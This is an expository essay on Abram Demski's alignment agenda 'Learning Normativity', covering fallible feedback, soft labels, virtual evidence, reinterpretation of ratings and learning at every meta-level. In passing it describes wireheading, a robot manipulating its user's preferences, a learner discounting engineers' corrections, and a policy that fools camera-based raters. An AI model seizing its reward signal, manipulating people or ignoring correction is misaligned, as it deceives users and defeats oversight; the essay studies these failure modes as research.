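# The desiderata in Abram Demski's "Learning Normativity: A Research Agenda"

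## What "learning normativity" means, and how it differs from learning rewards or copying people

Learning normativity is a research agenda in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people would want. Abram Demski set it out in *Learning Normativity* (2020), posted on a forum for alignment researchers while he was working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The agenda asks how a machine can learn correct behaviour when every source of information about it is fallible. Teachers make mistakes, instructions can be wrong, and even dictionaries contain spelling errors. Demski listed nine properties a learner would need to cope with all of this at once.

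Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the fuzzy sense that people convey with "should". Philosophers use the word for much the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* contrasts the thought that you shouldn't drink another Dr. Pepper with the thought that you have already had two. Only the first thought, by itself, implies anything about what to do. Demski's examples go beyond conduct to include spelling, grammar and sound reasoning.

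### How machines usually learn what to do

Most machine learning starts from a loss function, a formula that scores a system's outputs. Training adjusts the system to lower the score. A reward or utility function does the same job, except that higher scores are better. In imitation learning, the formula measures how far the system departs from what people did or wrote. OpenAI's GPT language models were first trained this way. The model assigns probabilities to the next word of a human text, and training raises the probability of the word the writer used.

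Reinforcement learning trains a system on a reward score instead of human examples. The system tries different outputs, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. When nobody can write the reward down, developers can collect human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward score can differ from what people care about. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that stands in for a goal stops tracking that goal once someone optimises the measure hard. In wireheading, an extreme case, a system gains reward by taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. Demski gives a reason to expect wireheading from a system that learns by modelling its surroundings. If reward arrives whenever somebody presses a button, the most accurate model of reward is a model of the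 button. The model people would prefer, in which reward comes from somebody's values, may well predict reward less accurately.

In value learning, the machine has to infer what people want, but somebody must still specify how it should do so, which is a meta-level question. The first level is what to do, the second is how to judge what to do, the third is how to learn that judgement, and so on.

A Bayesian learner holds several hypotheses and gives each a probability. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a child thinks "mice" and "mouses" are equally likely to be the right plural, and assumes that speakers get it right 90% of the time. Hearing "mice" once raises the child's probability for "mice" to 90%, and then hearing "mouses" lowers it back to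 50%. After hearing "mice" ten times and "mouses" once, the child is almost certain that "mice" is right, despite the one error.

### Language as the model case

Language is also Demski's main example. People constantly misspeak and mistype, yet a child exposed to many of these errors still learns a notion of right and wrong usage that differs from what people actually say. Humans sometimes learn a mistake and keep it, but they have a notion of *not* doing so, which a system that only reproduces the statistics of text lacks. Demski describes the child's method as something like learning from unlabelled data while throwing out whatever is probably wrong.

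People also recognise correct usage better than they produce it, so they often notice mistakes when they reread their own writing. Demski thinks a learner that can spot its own errors can generate its own corrections, and so improve without a better teacher.

No one knows all the rules of grammar. Native speakers apply them fluently but cannot state them in full, and much of linguistics is an attempt to work them out. The rules people can state usually hold and are somewhat useful for teaching, although children are generally fluent before anyone teaches them explicit grammar. Demski compares the linguist to a philosopher who struggles for years to define a concept that many people already apply correctly by intuition.

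Common usage, a competent speaker's verdict and a stated rule are each good evidence of what is correct in a language, but none of them defines it. A phrase can be common and wrong, a speaker can mark a good sentence as bad, and a rule can forbid something that every careful writer does. Yet basically everyone learns to speak, so people can learn a standard that nobody can write down. Demski connects this to what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls inaccessible information, which an intelligent system may learn even though nobody can construct a fully trustworthy training signal for it.

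Statisticians call the missing item a gold standard, a measure that they treat as true for practical purposes and use to score every other estimate. Demski points out that Bayesian learning does not strictly need one, and the child with the mice never received a certified answer. But the child did need the 90% figure and a sensible starting point, and with a bad enough error rate the same arithmetic would make the child confident in "mouses". Demski guesses that learning those starting assumptions from people would get a machine "99% of the way there", but that copying cannot supply the rest because people do not fully endorse their own reactions. Demski sets aside the question of whether 99% would be good enough for safety.

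### Values, imitation, approval and rules

Demski distinguishes normativity from four existing targets for a learning system, and the reasons are of different kinds.

Learning norms differs from value learning because norms result from complicated negotiation between people, so they need not maximise any set of values. Neighbours may share a norm about when it is too early to run a lawnmower, even if the agreed time is nobody's first choice and isn't the best by any sensible measure. The difference is perhaps smaller than it looks, since a value learner could count "keep to what we agreed" among the things people want. Jérémy Perret, who reviewed the agenda in June 2021, accepts the distinction and connects it to an earlier post by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, which describes norms as mainly about what *not* to do.

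The argument against imitation comes from language. People's behavior tells us a lot about norms, but people also do things they would not defend, and a system that copied them perfectly would do those things too.

Approval-directed learning comes closer to learning normativity. The system picks the action its overseer would rate most highly, whereas a reinforcement learner pursues reward over time. Demski thinks a system should interpret "good" and "bad" more in the approval-directed way, and objects only to treating the overseer's approval as final. Demski treats stated rules similarly, as very likely to apply in typical cases but not 100% true. As Perret explains, approval or a rulebook is a single level of feedback, while normativity also includes feedback about the approval and the rules.

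### Can an imitator beat its teachers?

Although correct usage has no definition, Demski thinks people could tell if a machine surpassed them at it. The machine would spell flawlessly, write more exciting stories than humans do, argue clearly and correctly, and have broader and more accurate general knowledge. Demski adds that GPT, trained only to imitate, "should never exceed human performance".

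There is a version of this remark that is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a model that learns perfectly from a pool of *k* experts who contribute equally. The model's behaviour is then the average of theirs, and so is its expected reward:

R(model) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert *k*)] / *k*

If the imitator samples faithfully, it never beats the best expert, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. It can do better at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a language model nearly always give its most likely output. This amounts to a majority vote among the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human chess games, each on games by players below a rating cap. With the temperature close to zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. A model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap, which they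 link to less diverse training data.

So "never" was too strong. But the vote cancels only the mistakes that people make separately and preserves the ones they share, which fits Demski's argument. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text from simulated experts who each made their own random errors. With 100 experts who each had only a fifth of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of queries correctly. Voting fails when non-experts hold the same misconception, which Abreu and colleagues note is often the case with real people. A model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know, or if it can combine facts that no single person held together. A system that always chose the most common usage would drop the typos but keep every popular error, so it still wouldn't separate common usage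 from correct usage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave another argument against the idea of a human ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote the page only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the next entry has to factorise. Commenters objected that a harder training task does not establish what a trained model will be like, and some disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the task is harder than "being an actual human". These objections did not refute his narrower claim that the incentive to improve does not stop at human level. That claim is compatible with Demski's aim, because a model that predicts human errors perfectly will still reproduce them when asked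 to write like a human.

Developers no longer stop at imitation. After training a model to predict text, they apply fine-tuning and RLHF, as the essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* mentions. In some fields they have a far better signal than human ratings. In automated theorem proving, for example, the reward is typically pass or fail on a completed proof, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). The checker is usually Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

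The most striking AI results in mathematics come with proofs of this kind. Quanta Magazine reported that in September 2026, 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", resolving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observed that anyone can run the Lean check, so nobody has to trust OpenAI about the mathematics. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, by two routes. One of them uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted, and joked that this route might be nonsense, since only the other one had a Lean proof so far.

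That is very close to having a gold standard, but people must still judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant and how much it covers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the accompanying papers assert infinitely many. Demski drew no comparison with proof checkers, but it helps show the agenda's scope, which is everything that has no such checker, including apologies.

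### Is there one correct usage?

Perret's review criticizes the language example itself. The review was part of *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, an experiment by Shimi, Collman and Perret in peer-reviewing posts on that site. Perret argues that language as a whole has no single correct usage. Newspapers have different rules for how writers treat facts, and what readers will accept in a story varies by genre and by reader. These norms often conflict, and good storytelling is not an extension of good grammar. People who lay down rules for a language usually have a social or political purpose, and a child learning to talk doesn't need those rules. On this view, a "superhuman" writer would outperform people at many separate tasks, each with its own norms, rather than come closer to some ideal English.

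Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether language depends on public rules. Followers of Wittgenstein hold that it does, and that speakers can follow or break those rules. Followers of Chomsky locate language in individual minds, and hold that a mature speaker's grammatical judgements cannot be wrong in any linguistic sense. The paper *So language. Very prescribe. Wow* defends the public-rules view, using the deliberately broken English of the "doge" internet meme as evidence. Schlangen goes further in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, arguing that public, authoritative standards are what ground language. Demski needs the public-rules view to be at least partly right, because the claim that a qualified speaker can mislabel a sentence makes little sense on the Chomskyan view. The typos count as mistakes on either view, since they are errors even by the speaker's own standards.

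Perret's objection seriously weakens the idea of a single standard that a machine could approach and then surpass, but it weakens the claim about evidence much less. Within a newsroom or a genre, custom, editors and style guides are all still fallible, and a learner also has to work out whose norms apply. An exchange under the original post also suggests that the agenda doesn't need a single ideal. A commenter proposed aiming for a mechanism that nobody can expect to improve on, rather than trying to get normativity "correct". Demski agreed and wanted the design itself to ensure this. If people could say what a rival mechanism did better, they could tell the system, and it would take that into account.

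Adam Shimi had suggested in the same thread that rules might fail only because language keeps changing. If French stood still, its official authority, the Académie française, might end up with a pretty good set of rules. Demski admitted to not having thought about change, but replied that English frozen today would show the same features. Statistics of use would still not capture the rules perfectly, and people could state only some of the rules and would get some of those wrong. Demski conceded, though, that if people keep revising their usage and their opinions about proper usage, the language changes, even if they see each revision as merely fixing a flaw.

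### The nine demands

Demski sorts the requirements under three headings, each with two related demands.

- No perfect feedback: the system can learn even though any one piece of data may be corrupt.
  - Uncertain feedback: people can supply data in an uncertain form, and the system still learns significant things when nothing is certain.
  - Reinterpretable feedback: the system has rich hypotheses about what feedback means, which help it to spot corrupt feedback and to use imperfect feedback.
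- No perfect loss function: at no level do designers expect to supply a single function they would be happy to see optimised.
  - Learning at all levels: the system learns at every meta-level instead of holding some level fixed.
  - Between-level sharing: the levels never end, so what the system learns at one must inform the others.
- Process-level feedback: people can comment on how the system reaches its answers, as well as on the answers.
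  - Whole-process feedback: such comments can reach every part of the system that adapts, including the part that handles feedback.
  - Learned generalisation of process feedback: from verdicts on particular hypotheses, the system learns which kinds of hypothesis are good or bad.

The indented items are what Demski calls additional desiderata, not steps towards the heading above them. Demski warns that a design might do much to handle imperfect feedback but little to handle uncertain or reinterpretable feedback.

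## Feedback that may be wrong, uncertain or misunderstood

Standard reward learning partly meets No Perfect Feedback, Demski's demand that a system can learn even if any one piece of data is corrupt. It fits a reward model to thousands of ratings, which averages out raters' random mistakes. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025), the 2017 work behind modern RLHF accounted for such mistakes by simulating raters who gave the wrong answer a fixed 10% of the time.

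Averaging ratings, like taking a majority vote among imitated experts, preserves the mistakes that raters share. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. Their positive feedback then rewarded the wrong behaviour. Averaging more ratings from the same camera angle would not have corrected the error.

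### One label, recorded four ways

Uncertain Feedback concerns labels that people give with less than full confidence. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time, for good and bad actions alike, calls an action bad. The rater is nine times as likely to give that label if the action is bad as if it is good, so the label is 9 to 1 evidence that the action is bad.

A hard label records "bad" as a fact, without accounting for the error rate. The probability that the action is bad goes to 100% and stays there, because no finite amount of contrary evidence can change a Bayesian learner's certainty. If another rater then supplies a hard label of "good", the two labels contradict each other, and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

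A soft label records "90% bad, 10% good". Training then typically minimises this loss, where *p* is the model's probability that the action is bad:

loss = −[0.9 log *p* + 0.1 log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.9, so training moves the model towards 90% rather than certainty. *Learning Normativity* mentions two existing uses of soft labels. In expectation-maximisation, a system assigns soft labels to its own data, learns from them, and repeats. In "less than one"-shot learning, soft labels carry enough extra information for a system to learn more categories than it has examples.

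A Jeffrey update, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, sets the learner's probability to a stated value and then adjusts its other beliefs to match. For any other claim *A*:

P_new(*A*) = 0.9 × P_old(*A* | bad) + 0.1 × P_old(*A* | good)

In Demski's example, somebody labels an image as 90% likely to be a cat and 9% likely to be a dog, with the last 1% spread over everything else.

Virtual evidence, which Judea Pearl introduced, states only how strong the evidence is and leaves the resulting probability to the learner:

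new odds = old odds × 9

The difference shows up when the learner already has an opinion.

| How the learner records "bad" | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 100% | 100% |
| Jeffrey update to 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Virtual evidence of 9 to 1 | 90% | about 8% |

With virtual evidence, a learner that starts at 1% goes from odds of 1:99 to 9:99, or one chance in twelve. The Jeffrey update moves the same learner to 90%, which would normally take evidence of 891:1. It would also lower a learner's confidence that the action was bad from 99% to 90%, even though the rater agreed with the learner.

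Demski objects that Jeffrey updates require somebody to be confident that the stated probabilities are correct, which will probably be a big problem in practice. In a written remark published alongside a June 2020 talk, Demski described virtual evidence as equivalent to Jeffrey's method but more practical. Any Jeffrey update matches virtual evidence of some strength, but that strength depends on the learner's initial probabilities, which a rater usually doesn't know.

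The literature gives little guidance on which method to use. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) says that most earlier comparisons avoid taking a concrete stand. Bart Jacobs, in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018), suggests that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting what a learner believes and Pearl's is for improving it. If the rater has already weighed everything the learner knows, the learner should adopt the rater's 90%, as Jeffrey's rule does. A rater who saw one action for ten seconds has supplied one more piece of evidence, so Pearl's method of virtual evidence fits better.

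Now suppose two more raters call the same action good, each with a strength of 5 to 1. Starting from 50%, virtual evidence takes the odds that the action is bad from 9 to 1 down to 9 to 25, a probability of about 26%. The learner now rates the action as probably good, although nobody withdrew the first label. The order of the labels makes no difference, because the update multiplies their strengths. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, ask whether repeated revisions commute in this way. Two Jeffrey updates on the same question do not commute, since the later one overwrites the earlier.

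Virtual evidence still requires someone to choose the strengths, here 9 and 5. Multiplying them also assumes the raters make mistakes independently. If the third rater copied the second, the odds should be 9 to 5, and the action is still probably bad.

### Changing what a label meant

The two contrary labels outweighed the first one, but the system did not reinterpret it, and it will always count 9 to 1 for "bad". Reinterpretable Feedback requires that the system can revise that ratio, even for labels it received long ago.

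One of Demski's examples is a rater whose feedback gets worse right before lunch. Suppose the system learns that labels from just before lunch are no better than coin flips, so each has a strength of 1:1. If the original "bad" label came before lunch, the odds that the action is bad fall from 9:25 to 1:25, and the probability falls from 26% to about 4%. If the two "good" labels came before lunch instead, only the "bad" label still counts, and the probability returns to 90%. The system can make these revisions without new ratings, but only if it kept the labels and the times they arrived, since it could not work out either answer from the 26% alone.

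The system also doesn't need to be certain that pre-lunch labels are unreliable. If it thinks there is an even chance that they are coin flips, it should treat the "bad" label as 7-to-3 evidence. Demski also mentions the story that judges are harsher before lunch. That would call for a different correction, because a harsh rater's "bad" is weak evidence while their "good" is fairly strong evidence.

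The categories used in feedback can be flawed, as can the raters' judgments. Suppose people label thousands of foods as fruit or vegetable, and the system later concludes that the distinction is useless for both botany and cooking. Demski doesn't want it to discard the labels, because they might still show, for example, which foods people find sweet or serve with meat. The same goes for lessons in formal grammar if the grammatical categories turn out to be less well founded than the teacher claimed.

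Feedback can also have more than one meaning. People who call something "weird" often mean that it is unusual, but sometimes that it is bad. When they say they don't understand something, they often mean that they don't endorse it. Demski therefore wants the system to consider a range of possible interpretations for each piece of feedback, and to learn what people mean by what they say.

Standard reward learning cannot revise how it interprets feedback. Its designers decide in advance that a higher rating means more reward, so a rater's remark about being hungry does not change how the rating is interpreted. Demski's first trial design had a similar fault, because it translated each piece of feedback into an update that was then "fixed forever". Demski called this the design's most significant problem.

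### Listening and reinterpreting at once

In December 2020 Demski added two clarifying demands in a follow-up post, *Recursive Quantilizers II*. Robust Listening requires that the system never be able to ignore people entirely, so that they can correct it if it goes off course. Arbitrary Reinterpretation lets the system completely revise its interpretation of any feedback, using a rich model of the people who gave it.

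Demski admits that these desiderata are in tension. A system that can weight pre-lunch labels at odds of 1 to 1, so that they count for nothing, can do the same to every label. It could even weight a "bad" label at 1 to 9, as though the rater had meant "good". If an engineer objects, the system can discount that feedback too.

Demski proposes putting all the feedback into one pool and going through it repeatedly. In the first pass, a scoring rule written by people interprets the feedback literally, turning explicit ratings into numbers and ignoring comments and context. Training uses the scores to select candidate systems, which learn to judge other candidates as well as to do the task. In the second pass, these candidates reinterpret the whole pool a little less literally, and their judgements are used to select the next batch. The passes continue until another one would change nothing,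 or until the designers stop for safety reasons. People then try out the result, add new feedback to the pool, and restart training from scratch.

Suppose the pool contains a "bad" label given at 11:50 and a remark by the same rater that they are hopeless before lunch. The first pass counts the label at its full weight of 9 to 1 and ignores the remark. If the selected candidates can interpret enough English, the second pass uses the remark to give the label less weight.

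Some candidates may dismiss any criticism of themselves. People can add ratings against this behaviour, and the first pass applies those ratings literally, so it rejects the candidates before they can explain the criticism away. People can also give low ratings to candidates that fail to penalise the behaviour in others.

The scheme is plausible as an ideal, but Demski concedes that restarting after every interaction would be intractable. In the practical version, people add feedback between passes, which Demski says puts Robust Listening "at serious risk". A partly trained system can stop listening on important matters because it is sure that people are mistaken. Demski would therefore restart often early in training, when the system is least able to interpret feedback.

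The literal pass also has a weakness, because the robot-hand ratings, taken literally, favour a hand that hovers in front of the ball. Later passes can correct this only if something else in the pool shows that the camera angle is the problem and the first candidates are good enough to use that evidence.

Rohin Shah raised a different problem in the comments. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock the system into a bad outcome. If the order doesn't matter, the system can't consistently improve its interpretation over time. Demski replied that restarting avoids both problems. All the feedback so far shapes the first pass, so no label counts as early, and interpretation improves with each pass rather than with each label. Shah still thought that the first few pieces of feedback would determine the first batch of candidates, and therefore everything after it. Demski called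 this "pretty solidly wrong" for a system that restarts. Shah suspected a deeper misunderstanding, but thought that finding it would take pseudocode and probably wasn't worth the effort, and the exchange ended there.

Demski seems to be right on the narrow point. Even an ordinary Bayesian learner that is unsure about both the action and the rater reaches the same conclusion whatever order the labels arrive in, and it revises old labels as it learns about lunch. But it can only consider explanations that its designers included, so it falls well short of Arbitrary Reinterpretation. Shah's worry also applies in another form. A bad first pass can lock in a bad interpretation even if no single early label can, and a system that can't practically restart still has early labels.

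### Two simpler ways to interpret people

In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed starting from the assumption that somebody is trying to communicate. In his example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe".

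Taken literally, "round" means the circle, "red" leaves the triangle and the circle equally likely, and "not a pipe" rules nothing out. But Bob knows that Alice chose the message most likely to make him guess correctly. She would have said "round" for the circle, so "red" must mean the triangle. She had a better message than "not a pipe" for either red object, so "not a pipe" must mean the square. Repeating this reasoning doesn't change Bob's interpretation of any message.

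Wentworth suggests that an AI could treat people's instructions, and even its own source code, in this way. If the program contained a small bug, the AI might recognise that the programmers meant something else. The starting point would only have to be close enough for the process to converge on what people intended. Wentworth acknowledges that real people don't think through many levels of implication, so the AI needs a decent model of how they choose their words. He also says the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment". Many different codes would also work for Alice and Bob, provided both use the same one.

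Demski agreed that a system must recognise feedback as an attempt to communicate, but thought this was the wrong place to start, because it would mean hard-coding one model of communication that the system might never get beyond. Demski would rather build a system that can learn at every level, and then teach it about communication. Treating the source code as a message might let the system escape the built-in model, but Demski expected that to be very difficult. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism and said there was "essentially no theory" to show that it could be done.

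The example shows why a wrong model of communication is risky. If Alice has the circle and carelessly says "red", clever Bob is certain that she has the triangle, while literal Bob still gives the circle a 50% chance. A commenter on Wentworth's post cited research in which assuming a literal human was more robust than assuming one who is deliberately teaching, presumably for this reason. This research gives some support to Demski's literal first pass.

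Shah's suggestion was simpler still. Often it may be enough to make feedback uncertain, as the Boltzmann model does. It assumes that people choose better options more often but sometimes choose any of them:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options

In the Boltzmann model of human choice, β measures how reliably people choose the better option. If a rater picks the better of two options nine times out of ten, β times the difference in value between the options is about 2.2. RLHF usually applies this model to comparisons. Shah suspected that the model works simply because it treats feedback as uncertain.

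Demski accepted that the Boltzmann model works well for current systems but expected it to fail as systems become more capable. The model implies that the most common choice is the most valuable one, which is false wherever errors outnumber correct choices, as they do in many experiments on human biases. If 80% of people fall for a trick question, a Boltzmann learner infers that they value the wrong answer more, and more data increases its confidence. It also cannot use the fact that people admit to certain errors, such as the judges' errors before lunch.

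Shah agreed that designers would have to update the model as systems became more capable, but didn't think they needed one that would work at any level of capability. Shah also distinguished the training method from the agent it produces. A language model trained on the Boltzmann assumption might still learn to interpret instructions sensibly. That may well happen where most feedback is right, but on the trick question the same training would penalise the agent for giving the correct answer.

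### Evidence that answers to other evidence

In a 2025 essay Demski went further and argued that evidence and prediction are the same kind of thing, judgements. He modelled both as traders in a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a claim turns out to be true. A hard label is like a trader with unlimited money who buys until the price reaches $1. A softer label is like a trader with limited funds who pushes the price up, then gains or loses money as later judgements come in. A rater who keeps losing money on labels given before lunch would gradually lose influence over the price.

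Demski wants this because AI companies can train models well on mathematics, where the feedback is good, but on vaguer questions the feedback on an answer may be no more reliable than the reasoning behind the answer. Each should therefore be able to correct the other. One commenter objected that philosophy, unlike mathematics, has no proofs to settle the bets, so people who start with different intuitions would reach different conclusions. The market also handles some of Demski's cases better than others. It can reduce the influence of a bad source, but that alone would not reveal that "weird" meant "bad".

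Two other works from 2025, neither of them a response to Demski, show how well ordinary methods handle imperfect feedback. Metz and colleagues trained reward models on six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of which situations are good, and comparisons between such descriptions. They tested the models in ten simulated environments, mostly involving walking robots and road traffic. Models trained on descriptions withstood noise best. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent, perhaps because it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences. Averaging all six models worked as well as the best single type for one simulated robot, but no better than the average type for another.

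This supports Demski's view that a learner should accept many kinds of feedback, but it barely tests the harder demands. A program generated all the feedback from a known true reward and added normally distributed noise. The meaning of each type of feedback was also fixed in advance, so the learner had nothing to reinterpret.

Lang and Forré come much closer by proposing to model what the evaluator *believed* the AI had done. If the evaluator thought the robot hand was holding the ball, the positive rating should count in favour of holding the ball, not hovering in front of it. In their theory, an evaluator adds up the value of every feature they believe is present. With enough varied examples, the learner can work out how much the evaluator values each feature and apply those values to what really happened.

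One of their examples involves code with security holes. If the evaluator never notices a hole in any sample, the ratings contain no information about holes, and a learner might even reward them. Suppose instead that the evaluator gives 2 points to code that looks valid and −3 to valid code in which they spot a hole. The learner can then infer that a hole is worth −5. If the first piece of code also had a hole, which the evaluator missed, the learner can correct its score from 2 to −3. This is reinterpretation in Demski's sense, because the mistaken label is still useful once the learner knows what the evaluator was thinking.

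The learner's concepts don't have to match the evaluator's, as long as a suitable translation between them exists. The fruit and vegetable labels would need such a translation too. But the work is theoretical, and it assumes that somebody can supply an adequate model of the evaluator's beliefs. Demski saw the same difficulty in Wentworth's proposal. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a large AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model that might share the evaluator's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal.

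## No final loss function: learning at every level from little feedback

A model of the evaluator, like the one Lang and Forré need, is one more thing designers can get wrong. The desideratum No Perfect Loss Function assumes that corrupt feedback and Goodhart's law will keep them from getting a loss function exactly right at any level. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski explains that designers mean something like "good things are roughly in this direction", but a loss function specifies that "good things are precisely this".

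### Pushing the problem back

Suppose designers are building a household robot to bring Ruth a drink every morning. They could write her values down as a score, with 1 point for each cup of tea and 0 for coffee. But they don't know her values very well, and a robot that optimises this score hard will bring her forty cups of tea instead of one.

They could instead have the robot learn the score from Ruth's choices. Then nobody has to know in advance what she likes, but the designers must specify how her choices reveal it. Assistance games take this approach. A person and a machine both work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine must infer it from the person's behaviour, using a rule that the designers usually fix in advance. The same is true of inverse reinforcement learning, the wider study of inferring goals from behaviour. It usually assumes that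 people choose optimally, or optimally with random slips, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

A bad rule can lead the robot to manipulate Ruth. If the rule is that Ruth wants whatever she says she wants, the robot can score well by talking her into wanting the drink that is easiest to make. Demski points out that this rule predicts her feedback accurately, so learning from that feedback would favor it.

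The designers could also have the robot learn the rule. People might tell it that Ruth reaches for the tea half asleep, or that a drink somebody talked her into doesn't count. The robot can then correct its mistakes about what her choices mean, but the designers must still specify how it learns from such remarks and which ones it trusts. If the robot learns this too, they need a way to score that learning.

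Demski thinks each step back is worth taking, because people can provide a rough loss function and some useful feedback at every level. But each step also leaves a new function to specify, so Learning at All Levels requires a system that treats no level as final.

### Why watching Ruth is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann show how serious the problem is for a robot that learns only from behaviour. They split a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). If Ruth picks tea over coffee every morning, at least three explanations fit.

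| Explanation | How Ruth chooses | Value of tea | Value of coffee | What the robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes what she values most | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Perverse | Takes what she values least | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent | Takes tea out of habit | 0 | 0 | Either |

Watching her for more mornings won't help, since all three explanations predict tea every time. The theorem even assumes that the robot already knows what Ruth would do in every possible situation. Asking her won't help either, because her answer is one more action, and a perverse Ruth who wanted coffee would say "tea".

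Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough, so the robot can't rule out a very bad outcome. Whatever it does, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

The usual way around a "no free lunch" result like this is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Ruth's behaviour, and the indifferent one adds little more than a line saying that nothing has any value. Adding two minus signs turns any explanation into its opposite, because picking the lowest score on −*R*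 is the same as picking the highest on *R*. So we can't use simplicity to tell Ruth's values from their exact reverse.

The explanation that people would find sensible is probably much longer, because it has to describe Ruth's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price she will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, while the other two parts are proofs that hold for any reasonable programming language.

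People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a minimal set would let a machine infer the rest from data. *Learning Normativity* describes Armstrong's remedy as giving the learner the right prior information.

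Demski worries that somebody has to get that information from people, who can't state all of it. If a machine learns it from them, that learning needs its own loss function at the next level up. Demski presents the agenda as groundwork for Armstrong's remedy, but adds that Armstrong may disagree.

A short, permanent list of assumptions looks unlikely to be enough, given the research Armstrong and Mindermann cite. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. If such a list were enough, the designers could stop there, and much of Demski's agenda would be unnecessary.

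### One learner for all the levels

Designers can't build a separate learner for each of infinitely many levels, so Demski proposes to "collapse" the levels into one learner that takes feedback about any of them. What it learns at one level then helps at the others, which Demski calls Between-Level Sharing. For example, Occam's razor is a good starting rule at every level above the lowest, although the trouble with Ruth's tea shows that it isn't enough without other information.

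This could look like one more level on top of the rest. Demski answers with a comparison from mathematics, which has two kinds of infinite number. Ordinals describe positions in a sequence. After all the finite positions comes one called ω, and then ω + 1, which is further along. A supervisor in charge of every finite level would be at position ω, and somebody would still have to supervise it from ω + 1. Cardinals describe how many things there are, and adding one thing to an infinite collection doesn't change its size:

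ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀

Demski wants the collapsed learner to be like the cardinal. The learner would oversee itself as well as everything else, so adding a level would change nothing. The comparison clarifies the goal, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a learner.

A commenter objected that even this learner needs a formal framework, which it could never revise. The commenter added that if it could revise anything, only the laws of physics would limit what it became. Demski replied that a programmable computer is also a rigid structure, but one that assumes very little about the programs people will run on it. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program as a hypothesis, assumes more. It can learn almost any pattern, but it can't learn that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to choose between hypotheses. Demski wants something in between, a fixed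 mechanism that can learn any particular way of choosing hypotheses.

The commenter partly accepted this. A person's neurons keep learning in their own way, whatever the person believes about learning. But an AI might eventually need to consider different hardware, so even that part may not stay fixed.

Demski's reply shows that a fixed mechanism can support very flexible learning. However, a computer runs bad programs as readily as good ones, so the fewer assumptions are built into the mechanism, the more the outcome depends on what people put into it at the start. Another commenter on the original agenda doubted that the approach gains much unless the starting point is already benign in quite a strong sense.

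### Learning a lot from a few comments

Demski describes human feedback as rich but sparse. People can tell a learner how to think as well as how to act, but they don't do it often, and they can comment explicitly on only a limited number of levels. The nine demands clearly depend on learning from very little data, though that is not one of them.

Demski warns that uncertainty at a high level can make learning at lower levels almost impossible. Ruth's tea shows why. Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. It gives a probability *r* that she is rational and 1 − *r* that she is perverse, and treats this as independent of her taste in drinks. When she picks tea:

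P(prefers tea) = ½*r* / [½*r* + ½(1 − *r*)] = *r*

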